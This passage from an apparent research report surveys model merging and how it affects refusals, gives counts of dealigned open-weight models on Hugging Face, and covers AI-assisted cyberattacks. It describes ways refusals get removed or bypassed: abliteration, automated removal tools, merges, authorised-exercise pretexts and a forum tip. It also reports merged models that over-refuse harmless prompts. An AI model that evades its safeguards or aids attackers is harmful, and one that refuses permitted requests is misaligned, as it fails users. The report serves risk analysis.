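Hu and colleagues also found that post-training had made the models far too confident. On GPQA, average confidence rose from about 40% to more than 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Blending brought much of the calibration back. It looks as though post-training had covered up some of what the base model could do, and mixing the base model back in partly uncovered it. By the distinction between elicitation and new learning, this is elicitation. (It also brings back weights from before refusal training.)

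A merged model's good average score can hide failures on things one of its parent models could do. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) takes the questions that a specialist parent answered correctly and counts how many the merged model also gets right. Its method for preparing models to merge improved this figure in 20 of 25 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, but the merged models still got some of those questions wrong.

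### Merging against training on everything at once

Instead of merging a maths model and a coding model, a developer can train one model on both sets of data. This is called joint training, and it needs all the data in one place. Comparing a merged model with a jointly trained one is fairer than comparing it with the two original models, because joint training shows what someone could have built from the same data without merging.

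For MergeBench, He and colleagues trained five specialists, one per skill, from each of eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, then merged each model's five specialists. Plain averaging and DARE kept about 83% of the specialists' performance, TIES 85% and task arithmetic 87%. The best method, which merges only the most important part of each task vector, kept 90%. One of the five skills was safety, which the tests measured largely by refusals, so the percentages reflect both the merged models' ability and their tendency to refuse.

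Merging worked better with larger models and with post-trained models. Merges of the post-trained Gemma 2 9B outscored the specialists, reaching 105% of their performance with task arithmetic. Combining the skills may have improved each of them, or fine-tuning may have damaged the specialists, as it did many of the versions Hitit and colleagues collected.

Joint training generally gave better results on the five skills, especially when the skills didn't conflict and the researchers could balance the data, but the merged models kept more of the starting model's other knowledge. He and colleagues point out that training five specialists costs about as much as training one joint model. Merging is cheap only when the specialists have already been published.

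That exception matters for misuse because, if METR's imagined biology start-up published its model, other people could merge it with a related model and might keep most of the added skill. He and colleagues didn't test any dangerous skills, so their figure of 80% to 90% is only a rough guide to how much of a dangerous skill would survive merging. Still, the figure suggests that merging is better at spreading a skill than at creating one.

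Separate training can also miss the benefit that learning one skill has for another. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* compares five specialists with Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained jointly. The specialists matched or beat Tulu 3 at everything except coding, where Tulu 3 was considerably better. Tulu 3 may have learned to code better because it also trained on other material that the coding specialist never saw.

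The largest study is by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained nine specialists in mathematics, science and coding at each of several sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made 10,866 merges. They measured how well each merge predicted unseen text in those fields, where a lower error is better, and found that the average error followed a simple rule:

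error = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists in the merge, b is a small constant, and A is the total gain available. Each specialist's task vector has a part it shares with the others and a part unique to it. Averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the unique parts roughly in proportion to 1/k. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement from all nine, and six gave 90%. By eight specialists, the choice of merging method made little difference, with results at 32 billion parameters within about 2% of each other.

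Adding more specialists cannot reduce the error below the floor, which depends on the starting model and on what the specialists have in common. A bigger starting model lowers the floor. With all nine specialists merged, the error was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Only the developer can supply a better starting model, although hobbyists can add any number of specialists. This is good evidence for the ceiling argument, at least for merging.

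Wang and colleagues found that merged models predicted text nearly as well as jointly trained ones, using a tiny fraction of the computing if training the specialists isn't counted. Predicting text well isn't the same as doing a task well, though, and on ordinary tests the merges stopped improving sooner, after about three specialists. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) also found that gains level off. In its physics tests, merging two specialists from different fields worked better than merging two from the same field, although finance and medicine specialists interfered with each other.

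The case for merging is strongest on tasks that none of the parent models were trained for. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged specialist versions of Google's PaLM 2 models, which had up to 64 billion parameters. Merging eight large specialists often produced a model that was better at unfamiliar kinds of task than one trained on all the specialists' tasks together. The unfamiliar tasks were short language exercises, such as completing a sentence or working out which person a pronoun refers to. Merging worked best when the starting models could already do a fair amount without special training, so the merges were probably extending an existing ability.

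Mixing data doesn't always beat merging on familiar tasks either. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that merging gave a gain of 2% to 5% over data mixing when training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. However, they used a merging method they designed themselves, and these goals partly conflict, a situation in which He and colleagues would expect joint training to struggle.

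### Merged agents

Those tests were mostly short, but at least one controlled study used longer tasks. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which a model carries out errands for a user. McClendon trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on easy errands, another on medium ones, and a third on both kinds together, and merged the first two copies in two ways. One merge used TIES. The other used RAM+, which averages the weights that changed in both copies and slightly amplifies those that changed in only one. Each model then attempted 168 new errands, and a program also gave partial credit for unfinished ones.

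| Model | Errands completed | Average partial credit (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.6% | – |
| Easy-errand specialist | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| Medium-errand specialist | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| TIES merge | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5% | 0.46 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.54 |

Both merges completed slightly more errands than either specialist they were made from. The RAM+ merge completed 26 and the better specialist completed 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The jointly trained model completed 27. On partial credit, both merges scored clearly lower than the medium-errand specialist. Neither merge completed any of the 63 hardest errands, while every other model completed one.

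McClendon also considered picking whichever specialist did better on each errand. This would give an average partial credit of 0.58, higher than joint training and much higher than either merge. The merges scored closer to the average of their two parents than to the better parent, as one would expect if merging averages competence.

The task vectors help explain why the choice of method hardly mattered. Fine-tuning had changed many of the same weights in both specialists, but in the same direction only 52% of the time, about as often as would happen by chance. TIES therefore had to resolve conflicts at nearly half of these weights, compared with one of the three weights in the worked example. It resolved each conflict by keeping the larger change, though a change's size may have nothing to do with its usefulness.

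This experiment tested only one pair of specialists, built with a short training run from an 8-billion-parameter model, which is much smaller than GLM-5.3. The two specialists differed more in the difficulty of their tasks than in their skills. Merging an agent that plans well with a model that knows a particular field might do better, but this evidence gives little reason to expect much from it.

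### The leaderboards of 2024

The belief that merging adds capability comes largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that Hugging Face ran. Around the start of 2024, merged models from hobbyists took many of the top places. Song and Zheng still cite those rankings as a sign that a well-chosen merge can outperform the models it combines.

The rankings are poor evidence because the test questions were public. If a model's training data includes the questions, its score partly measures memory, a problem known as contamination. Merging makes contamination harder to trace. A model that has memorised answers can pass them on to its merges, and to merges of those merges, and the people doing the merging may not know. People who choose models to merge by their rank will also tend to choose contaminated ones. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's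 tests with harder ones, partly because some models seemed to have trained on the old questions or very similar data.

The large number of merges also inflated the top scores. Suppose 100 people each publish a merge whose true accuracy is 60%, and test them all on the same 1,000 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the best merge will score about 64%. The real effect is smaller because merges of the same few models make many of the same mistakes, but making another merge is so easy that people could keep trying until one ranked first.

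Hitit and colleagues also used public tests and other people's fine-tuned models, so contamination could have affected their results. The effect was probably small, because if many of the fine-tuned models had memorised the answers, more than a quarter of them should have beaten their starting models. Wang and colleagues and McClendon trained their own specialists, so they had much more control over what the models had seen.

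### Developers merge too

AI companies also merge models. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the technical reports for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3 both mention merging during pre-training but give no details. The model a hobbyist downloads may therefore already have some of the benefit of merging.

The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes the Canadian company Cohere's practice more fully. Separate teams trained specialist models in areas such as coding, reasoning and safety, which Cohere then merged into one. It used weighted averages, with the weights chosen largely by hand, after SLERP and task vectors had brought no significant improvement. On most reasoning tests, the merged model stayed within a few percentage points of the reasoning specialist. Cohere had professional teams and 500 separate measures of quality, but its aim was still to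 lose as little as possible of the specialists' abilities.

Cohere also had advantages that a hobbyist lacks. It trained all its specialists from the same post-trained model and gave each a little of the others' training data to keep them compatible. The strongest reasoning specialist sometimes made the merge worse, but Cohere could choose or train a different one. After merging, it trained the model further to repair the damage. A hobbyist has to use published models as they are, and repairing a merge takes the data, chips and expertise that merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

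## What merging does to a model's refusals

Merging applies the same formula to every weight, including the ones that make a model refuse. Researchers have found that when someone merges an assistant that refuses harmful requests with a version that doesn't, the result can behave like either parent, fall somewhere in between, or, in a few cases, comply more often than both.

### Half the weights isn't half the refusals

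Refusal depends largely on how far a model's internal activity moves in one direction, which is why abliteration works. Suppose a safe assistant's activity moves 10 units in this direction for a blunt harmful question and 6 for a subtler one, and the assistant refuses whenever the movement is above 4. A dealigned copy's activity doesn't move in this direction at all. If averaging the two models halves the movement, the merged model's activity moves 5 units for the blunt question, which it still refuses, but only 3 for the subtle one, which it answers. A test could therefore suggest that merging kept the refusals or removed them, depending on how blunt its questions were.

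The example shows why a merged model's compliance rate can be far from the average of its parents' rates, although real networks have many layers, and averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour so neatly. Merging can also restore refusals when one parent has lost them and the other still has them.

The valley of low error that Song and Zheng describe lets related models merge, but the error is low only on what researchers choose to measure, such as predicting ordinary text. A merged model can stay in the valley and still refuse less often than either parent.

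### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models could inherit a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. To address this, they treated safety as another skill, including examples of safe answers in the data used to decide how much of each parent to keep.

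Later results are more mixed than the title suggests. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged ordinary assistants with maths and coding specialists. Nobody had deliberately dealigned the specialists, but some refused much less than the assistants. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and how many school-level word problems it solved. It leaves out scores from merges that could no longer follow instructions or give a readable answer.

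| Model | Harmful requests answered | Word problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 assistant | 21.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 maths specialist | 42.0% | 79.0% |
| Ordinary merges of the two | 26.5–36.0% | 54.6–59.7% |
| Mistral assistant | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral maths specialist | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary merges of the two | 55.8–63.8% | 59.2–64.0% |

The Llama merges complied with harmful requests at rates between those of their parents. All three Mistral merges complied more often than both parents, although one did so by only one percentage point, or about four requests out of 400. The largest difference was nine points, which is harder to attribute to chance. On a second safety test, only one of the three clearly complied more often than both parents, and the other two complied about as often as the maths specialist.

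Merging a model with a less safe one doesn't always make it less safe. The Llama coding specialist answered 61.3% of the harmful requests, but one ordinary merge of it with the assistant answered only 17.3%, fewer than either parent. Merges of the same two models by other methods answered between 38% and 45%.

Merging also made the Llama models worse at the word problems. Each parent solved about 80% of them, but no merge of the two reached 60%. So a merge can lose ability even when both parents are good at the task, and a change in its refusals is a poor guide to changes in its other skills.

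### The parent that changed the most

A small experiment from July 2026 helps explain why one parent's behaviour can dominate. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They trained one to refuse harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, using about 262,000 examples, and the other to grade how harmful a medical question is on a four-level scale, using about 9,000. The first model refused 88% of harmful test prompts and the second refused 0.8%.

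Four methods of merging the two parents in equal shares gave refusal rates between 81% and 85%, compared with the roughly 44% expected if merging averaged the parents' behaviour. The grading skill almost disappeared. The specialist had graded 77% of questions correctly, but no merged model graded more than 13% correctly, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes. Refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as training on grading had. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so the changes barely opposed each other. Averaging halves both changes, which may leave enough of the refusal training to make a model refuse but too little of the grading training to preserve a delicate skill. Methods that settle conflicts in favour of larger changes add to the imbalance. When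 the two models conflicted over whether to raise or lower a weight, the refusal model's change was kept 73.5% of the time.

To check the explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. On its own, the retrained model refused 77% of harmful prompts, and the merges refused between 29% and 69%. The method that had kept the most refusals in the first experiment kept the fewest in the second, so someone choosing a merging method can't rely on its record with other models. Because the retrained model refused less even before merging, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the smaller changes to its weights.

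Inspecting the merged models' internals would not have revealed the damage. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (small units within a model's layers) that the grading specialist needed. In the first experiment, every merged model still relied on about half to two-thirds of those heads, yet none could grade.

The grading specialist had learned to reply with a grade and was not a dealigned model, so its 0.8% refusal rate doesn't mean it gave harmful help the other 99% of the time. The experiment also involved only one pair of very small models. If the size of a change matters in the same way for dealigned models, though, merging a model whose refusals were removed by a light edit with a heavily trained relative that still refuses could outweigh that edit. The merged model would then refuse more than its maker intended.

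Keeping refusals this way can also make a model less useful. The original Gemma model turned down 7% of harmless prompts, while the refusal specialist turned down 26% and its merges in the first experiment turned down 19% to 27%.

### What people's own merges do

Laboratory merges may not resemble the ones people publish. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, 744 of them made by merging. Most of the rest were compressed copies. Excluding those copies and the models of unclear origin, merges make up about a quarter of the remaining models. The count includes some models that never had refusal training, so not all of them had safeguards removed.

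The researchers tested twelve of the merges and their parents on 55 harmful prompts. The merges answered 65.8% and the parents 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers were also similarly harmful, averaging 4.0 for the merges and 3.8 for the parents on a scale from 1 to 5. In the same study, fine-tuning on unsafe or refusal-free data raised compliance from 20.6% to 77.6%, and abliteration raised it from 12.5% to 68.0%. Merging seems mostly to pass on compliance that someone else had already created in the parent models by other means.

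Individual merges varied around these averages. One combined a parent that answered 85.5% of the prompts with a second that answered 47.3%. The merged model answered 58.2%, closer to the second parent's rate, but its answers scored 4.65 for harmfulness, almost the same as the first parent's 4.69.

Makers of such merges often want more than compliance. Lin and colleagues describe people combining uncensored models with others chosen for their reasoning, but they didn't test whether any of the twelve merges reasoned better than its parents.

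### Is the base model a safety floor?

The most common ancestor that two models share is a base model, which can also be one of the models merged. Hu and colleagues blended assistants with their own base models and found that the blends scored slightly better on knowledge tests. Because a base model hasn't been through refusal training, they also ran two safety tests on the Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B blends.

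The first test, ToxiGen, concerns hateful statements about groups of people, and a higher score is safer. The Qwen assistant scored 82.8% and its base model 60.3%. All nine blends scored between 57.8% and 59.3%, so even the blend closest to the assistant lost all of the assistant's advantage over the base model. Gemma's assistant scored 86.4% and its blends between 43.2% and 58.2%. The Gemma base model and three of the blends all scored exactly 43.2%, which suggests that this is the lowest useful score on the test and that differences between these models can't be measured with it.

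The second test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The scores hardly changed. Qwen's blends got between 60.7% and 62.5%, compared with 60.8% for the base model and 58.4% for the assistant. Gemma's blends got between 57.2% and 58.8%, compared with about 56% for both parents. The best blends beat both parents by around two points, about as much as they gained on general knowledge. Blending seems to have drawn out slightly more of the models' knowledge in general, including dangerous knowledge.

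Hu and colleagues argue that none of this adds risk, because the base model is already public. They call it a "Safety Floor" and conclude that any blend of it with the assistant must be at least as safe. Their own results don't fit this argument, since all nine Qwen blends scored slightly lower than the base model on ToxiGen. The Mistral merges that complied more than both parents also show that a merge's compliance needn't fall between that of its parents.

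More seriously, the argument leaves out usefulness. The figures below are for Gemma 3 12B and the blend closest to the assistant.

| Test | Base model | Blend | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (higher is safer) | 43.2% | 58.2% | 86.4% |
| Hazardous knowledge | 56.2% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Following instructions | 19.4% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Hard competition maths | 16.3% | 55.1% | 55.8% |

The blend lost about two-thirds of the assistant's advantage on the toxicity test but almost none of its ability to follow instructions or do maths. A base model that tends to ramble may give a criminal little help even though it never refuses. If the blend refuses less than the assistant, it could be much more useful to a criminal than the base model, which would make the base model the wrong comparison.

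Like the ceiling argument about base models, this argument fails when the developer never published the base model. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss only as a finished assistant, but people can still merge it with fine-tuned or dealigned versions of itself.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that, for most popular assistants, people can already download a dealigned copy that follows instructions well, so a merged model with weaker refusals probably adds little to what is available. But this argument compares the merge with models that other people have already modified, so it wouldn't apply in the first days after a model's release, when there may be no dealigned copy yet.

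The ToxiGen results show that blending can undo part of post-training. But neither safety test included requests for dangerous help, so the results don't show how often a blend would refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

### Putting refusals back

If a model loses its refusals by accident during harmless fine-tuning, developers can restore some of them without more training by merging it with the original assistant. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues report that combining a specialist model's task vector with one from safety training made the model safer and preserved its usefulness.

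Ma and colleagues designed a merging method that tries to identify the weights that matter for safety and for each skill, and keeps the two sets of changes from affecting the same weights. Merging the Llama coding specialist with the assistant this way cut the specialist's compliance with harmful requests from 61.3% to 14.8% and its score on one coding test from 42.7% to 37.8%. Among larger models with 13 billion parameters, a merge of several specialists by this method complied with 4% of harmful requests, compared with 28% for the assistant alone and 35% for a merge by task arithmetic.

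The method was less successful at preserving maths ability. The repaired Mistral model complied with only 16% of harmful requests, but it solved 50.3% of the word problems, no more than the assistant alone, and so lost the specialist's 25-point advantage. The repaired Llama model solved 49.9%, though both its parents had solved about 80%. These results are hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' statement that their method preserves 95% of performance. Some of the apparent gain in safety could also come from lost ability, because a weaker model may try to help with a harmful request and fail.

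Adding more safe models to a merge doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues merged three to twelve models trained to be helpful, honest or harmless, and found that noise from the training data built up as they added models. Their merging method therefore filters out small changes, which they regard as mostly noise.

A repair like this helps a developer who wants a safe model, but the restored refusals are as easy to remove as any others, so it doesn't protect against someone who wants a model without them.

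### More willing and more able at once

None of these studies found a merged model that refuses less than its parents and is also more capable, which is what some people who merge dealigned models hope to get. Lin and colleagues measured the compliance of real community merges but not their ability. Ma and colleagues measured both, and their Mistral merges complied more than both parents but were worse at maths than the specialist. Hu and colleagues found blends that scored slightly higher on knowledge than both parents, but didn't test the blends for refusals.

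The nearest candidate for a more capable model without safeguards is probably a blend of Gemma 3 27B from that last study. It scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.4% for the base model and 47.8% for the assistant, and it kept most of the assistant's ability to follow instructions (75.6% against 80.6%). The researchers ran no safety tests on models of this size. Even if the blend complied more often than the assistant, it would still have to beat the base model, which has no refusal training, and its MMLU-Pro score was only 1.2 points higher.

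Testing the claim properly would require giving a dealigned merge and each of its parents the same harmful requests, and then the same difficult tasks, including some long ones, on subjects that none of the models refuses. Researchers wouldn't need to build anything new, because hundreds of suitable merges are already public, many with their parents listed.

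## Who makes modified models, how they spread and what they are used for

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of dealigned merges, but they are a small part of what people publish there. Compressed copies of other people's dealigned models are far more common, and many are small enough to run on a home computer. People use dealigned models for sexual role play, private research, security work and crime. By autumn 2026 there was strong evidence that criminals were using AI in real attacks, but the agencies reporting those attacks have not said whether anyone had removed the models' refusals.

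### Counting dealigned models

10a Labs made the most recent count by searching Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 classed 3,471 of the 17,727 candidates as original dealigned models, 8,164 as compressed copies, 547 as merges, 178 as malicious datasets and the remaining 30% as irrelevant.

These are counts of repositories, the pages where people publish model files, so many versions of nearly the same model from one person are counted separately. One maker published modified versions of models from 72 families in 79 days. GPT-5 sorted each candidate only once and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown, but the totals are good enough for rough proportions.

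Two earlier studies counted models on the same site.

| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Repositories | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 75% | 48% | 66% |
| Merges | 6.4% | – | 4.4% |

The totals differ partly because the studies counted different things. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, searched for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". The last of these will have picked up some models whose makers did not change the refusals. Lin and colleagues trained a program to infer a model's status from its description, parent models and training data.

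The study's download figures are misleading because its count includes models that never had safeguards. It reports that 25 of the models had more than a million downloads each and that one had over 19 million, but that one is Mistral's first base model, unmodified. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are unmodified releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI, and they account for about 40% of all downloads in the study.

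The repositories in Sokhansanj's data made up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face. They had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model at the time. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because a rented server may download the same model every time it starts.

### More models, mostly small ones

In the 22 months before a program automated the removal of safeguards, makers published about 89 original dealigned models a month. In the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of those who used the program stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

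Automation probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The program produced 132 of about 238 new originals in November 2025, its first month. The other 106 were more than the old monthly average. By early 2026 the program accounted for 54% of new originals, which leaves around 150 a month from other methods or from makers who didn't say what they used. Output may also have been growing before November, which an average over 22 months would hide.

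Most of this work goes into models far weaker than the best open ones. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so even the largest of these are about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. Sokhansanj also found that the most common size was about 8 billion. A model of that size is a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. In 2025, gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times as large, couldn't get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Small models have improved since then, but they are still an odd choice for someone planning a long, difficult attack.

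A count gives every model equal importance, though. One dealigned copy of GLM-5.3 could matter more than a thousand edited 8-billion-parameter models, but it would add only one to the total. 10a Labs also stopped collecting data in March 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, so its figures can't show how many people have edited models as strong as those.

Merges are only 4.4% of the total partly because compressed copies make up so much of it. Without the copies and the datasets, merges are about 14%. The equivalent figure from Lin and colleagues was about a quarter. They included older models, and 10a Labs found that merges most commonly involve Llama and Mistral models, so merging may have become less popular as other methods became easier. If hobbyists had found that merging reliably made dealigned models more capable, it would probably be more popular.

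### Makers and copiers

The people who remove refusals and the people who distribute the results are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 accounts that publish compressed copies, and only 24% of the makers do both. Most makers (61%) published a single model. Distribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

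Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but popular makers' models have far more. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals. These copies are on separate accounts and sites, so they stay up if the original is taken down. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

10a Labs argues that compression turns a published model into one that people can use. Hugging Face downloads don't obviously support this. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 48% of repositories but only 10% of downloads. He suggests that people download the full versions because these are easier to modify further, then compress them once they have finished modifying them.

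That 10% is uncertain because Sokhansanj treated any model without a compression label as uncompressed and counted downloads only from Hugging Face. A popular program for running models on home computers has its own model library, and 43% of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, a site for sharing code, mention that program. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

The applications also suggest that a shortage of modified models was not limiting their use. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before anyone automated the removal of safeguards, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of that home-computer library. One family of dealigned models, available there by default, powers 30% of the applications. Someone who already has a model that answers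 everything gains little from having 300 more to choose from each month.

Businesses also use community-modified models. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a dealigned model from a well-known hobbyist and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. Volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of it.

### How willing the published models are

Sokhansanj tested 20 published dealigned models and five unmodified models on 50 requests. The dealigned models complied 80.0% of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the dealigned models, a figure from an earlier version of the study. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge the answers, and on a sample of 300, its judgments about compliance matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time.

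The average covers very different requests. Some asked for help with making drugs or defrauding elderly people. But more than a quarter concerned Chinese rules, including requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence and for ways to organise an unsanctioned strike in Shenzhen. Few people outside China would call a model dangerous for writing the poem. But compliance also rose on requests for plainly harmful instructions, from about zero to more than 75%.

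Model size had no consistent effect on compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as one with 70 billion. This is consistent with the idea that removing refusals has little to do with how much a model knows. The five unmodified models did not include the originals of all 20 modified ones, so the 61-point gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of modification. One of the unmodified models complied with 39% of requests.

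The most compliant of the 20 models was a merge. Sokhansanj also tested one of the models that went into it, which refused more often, and he takes this as a sign that merging can make models less safe. The Mistral merges in the last section show that this is possible, but he didn't test the other models in the merge, and one of them may have been more compliant to begin with.

He also writes that modified models perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, but his experiment didn't test this. It recorded only that 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither.

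Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with 55 other harmful requests. The 84 models they had classed as uncensored answered 69% of them, and 22 ordinary models answered 23%. Requests about malware got the most answers, at 89%, and AI judges rated those answers 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness. But the judges only read the answers, so their ratings don't show whether the malware would work.

### Why people want them

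Makers usually describe what a model is for, and Lin and colleagues sorted these descriptions by keyword. A model can appear in more than one row.

| Declared use | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General "uncensored" use | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult stories | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
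| Offensive security | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

The study calls all ten "malicious functionalities", which is hard to defend for medical advice or for fiction about adults.

Commercial use is also mostly sexual. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $20 and $100 a month. It has also hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and after it banned them, some users disguised the characters as adults to get around the ban. To cause serious harm of this kind, a model only has to write fluently and not refuse, which small models could do years ago.

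Privacy is a common reason for running a model at home, because no company sees the conversation. An ordinary open-weight model is just as private as a dealigned one, so the dealigned one helps only when the subject also triggers refusals, as questions about drugs, sex or suicide often do. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may want both privacy and a model that is less likely to refuse.

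Models also refuse some professional tasks. Researchers edited one model, for example, so that it would summarise court documents about violent crime. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that dealigned models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

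Other people object to refusals on principle. Weidmann told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also thinks that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Sharing his worry about concentrated power does not require agreeing that everyone should have a model that helps with explosives.

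Some people want help with crime or violence. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a crime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get past a model's guardrails, and another user recommended a program that removes them automatically. These anecdotes show that such people know about dealigned models and want to use them, but they aren't evidence that the answers were any good or that anyone acted on them.

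Hunter worries more about the encouragement dealigned models give than about the information. He described a bubbly model telling a would-be bomber what a great idea he had, and imagined the effect on somebody with no other social connection. A model could do harm this way even if its bomb-making instructions were useless, and tests of knowledge or compliance don't measure this.

### A quarter or a sixteenth

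10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a dealigned model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier judged 14 of 229 GitHub applications (6%) malicious.

Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, though Lin and colleagues' data is also older. 10a Labs counted applications designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and those producing content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It classed every other application as ambiguous, so an ordinary private chatbot could not count as harmless. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read each project. The 14 projects they judged malicious were all for adult role play or stories, and none was for hacking.

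Of the 1,643 applications, 37% are general chatbots, the largest group. There are 257 cybersecurity tools of some kind, and a tool that tests a network for weaknesses can also be used to attack one. Only nine applications are dedicated malware generators. Most of the projects seem to have a small following. Together they have about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, an average of roughly seven each.

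However, a criminal with a working tool has little reason to publish it under a GitHub account. The 25% figure describes what people build in public, and criminals' private tools could be fewer or far more numerous.

One person maintains two of the malicious projects, which he presents as a master hacker and a malware generator. Both run on an existing dealigned model. He added instructions, tools and an interface but did not modify the model further. This made it easier to use for crime, but the model is no more capable than when he downloaded it.

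### AI in real attacks

In August 2026 a Chinese security engineer published Artex, free software for testing a network's defences by breaking into it. It works with any large language model and automates most stages of a break-in. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and state-backed hackers were using it against governments and companies around the world. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

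The alert, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people. Another attack went through a cloud backup service and led to attempted log-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to people testing their own systems. The engineer had removed the software from GitHub in October, but others had already copied it.

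On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a warning about such tools. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of hacking software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The resellers let attackers use models without an account in their own name.

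An attacker could therefore have used a dealigned model, an unmodified open-weight model, or a hosted model through a reseller. Neither agency's published account distinguishes between these. An attack would be evidence of harm from community modification only if it used a dealigned model and the original model would have refused the attacker's requests.

Many of the original models wouldn't have refused even without modification. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, and GLM-5.3 often cooperated when testers described an attack as an authorised exercise. Software like Artex can automatically include the same claim in its prompts on every attempt.

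The criminal market is poor evidence of which models attackers use. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and most of the rest explained how to build one at home for less than the criminal services charge. Some sellers said their product ran on GPT-J, a small EleutherAI model that never had refusals. Some sellers lie about which model they use. A Google Cloud report describes an underground service that claimed to have its own independent model but relied partly on jailbroken commercial ones.

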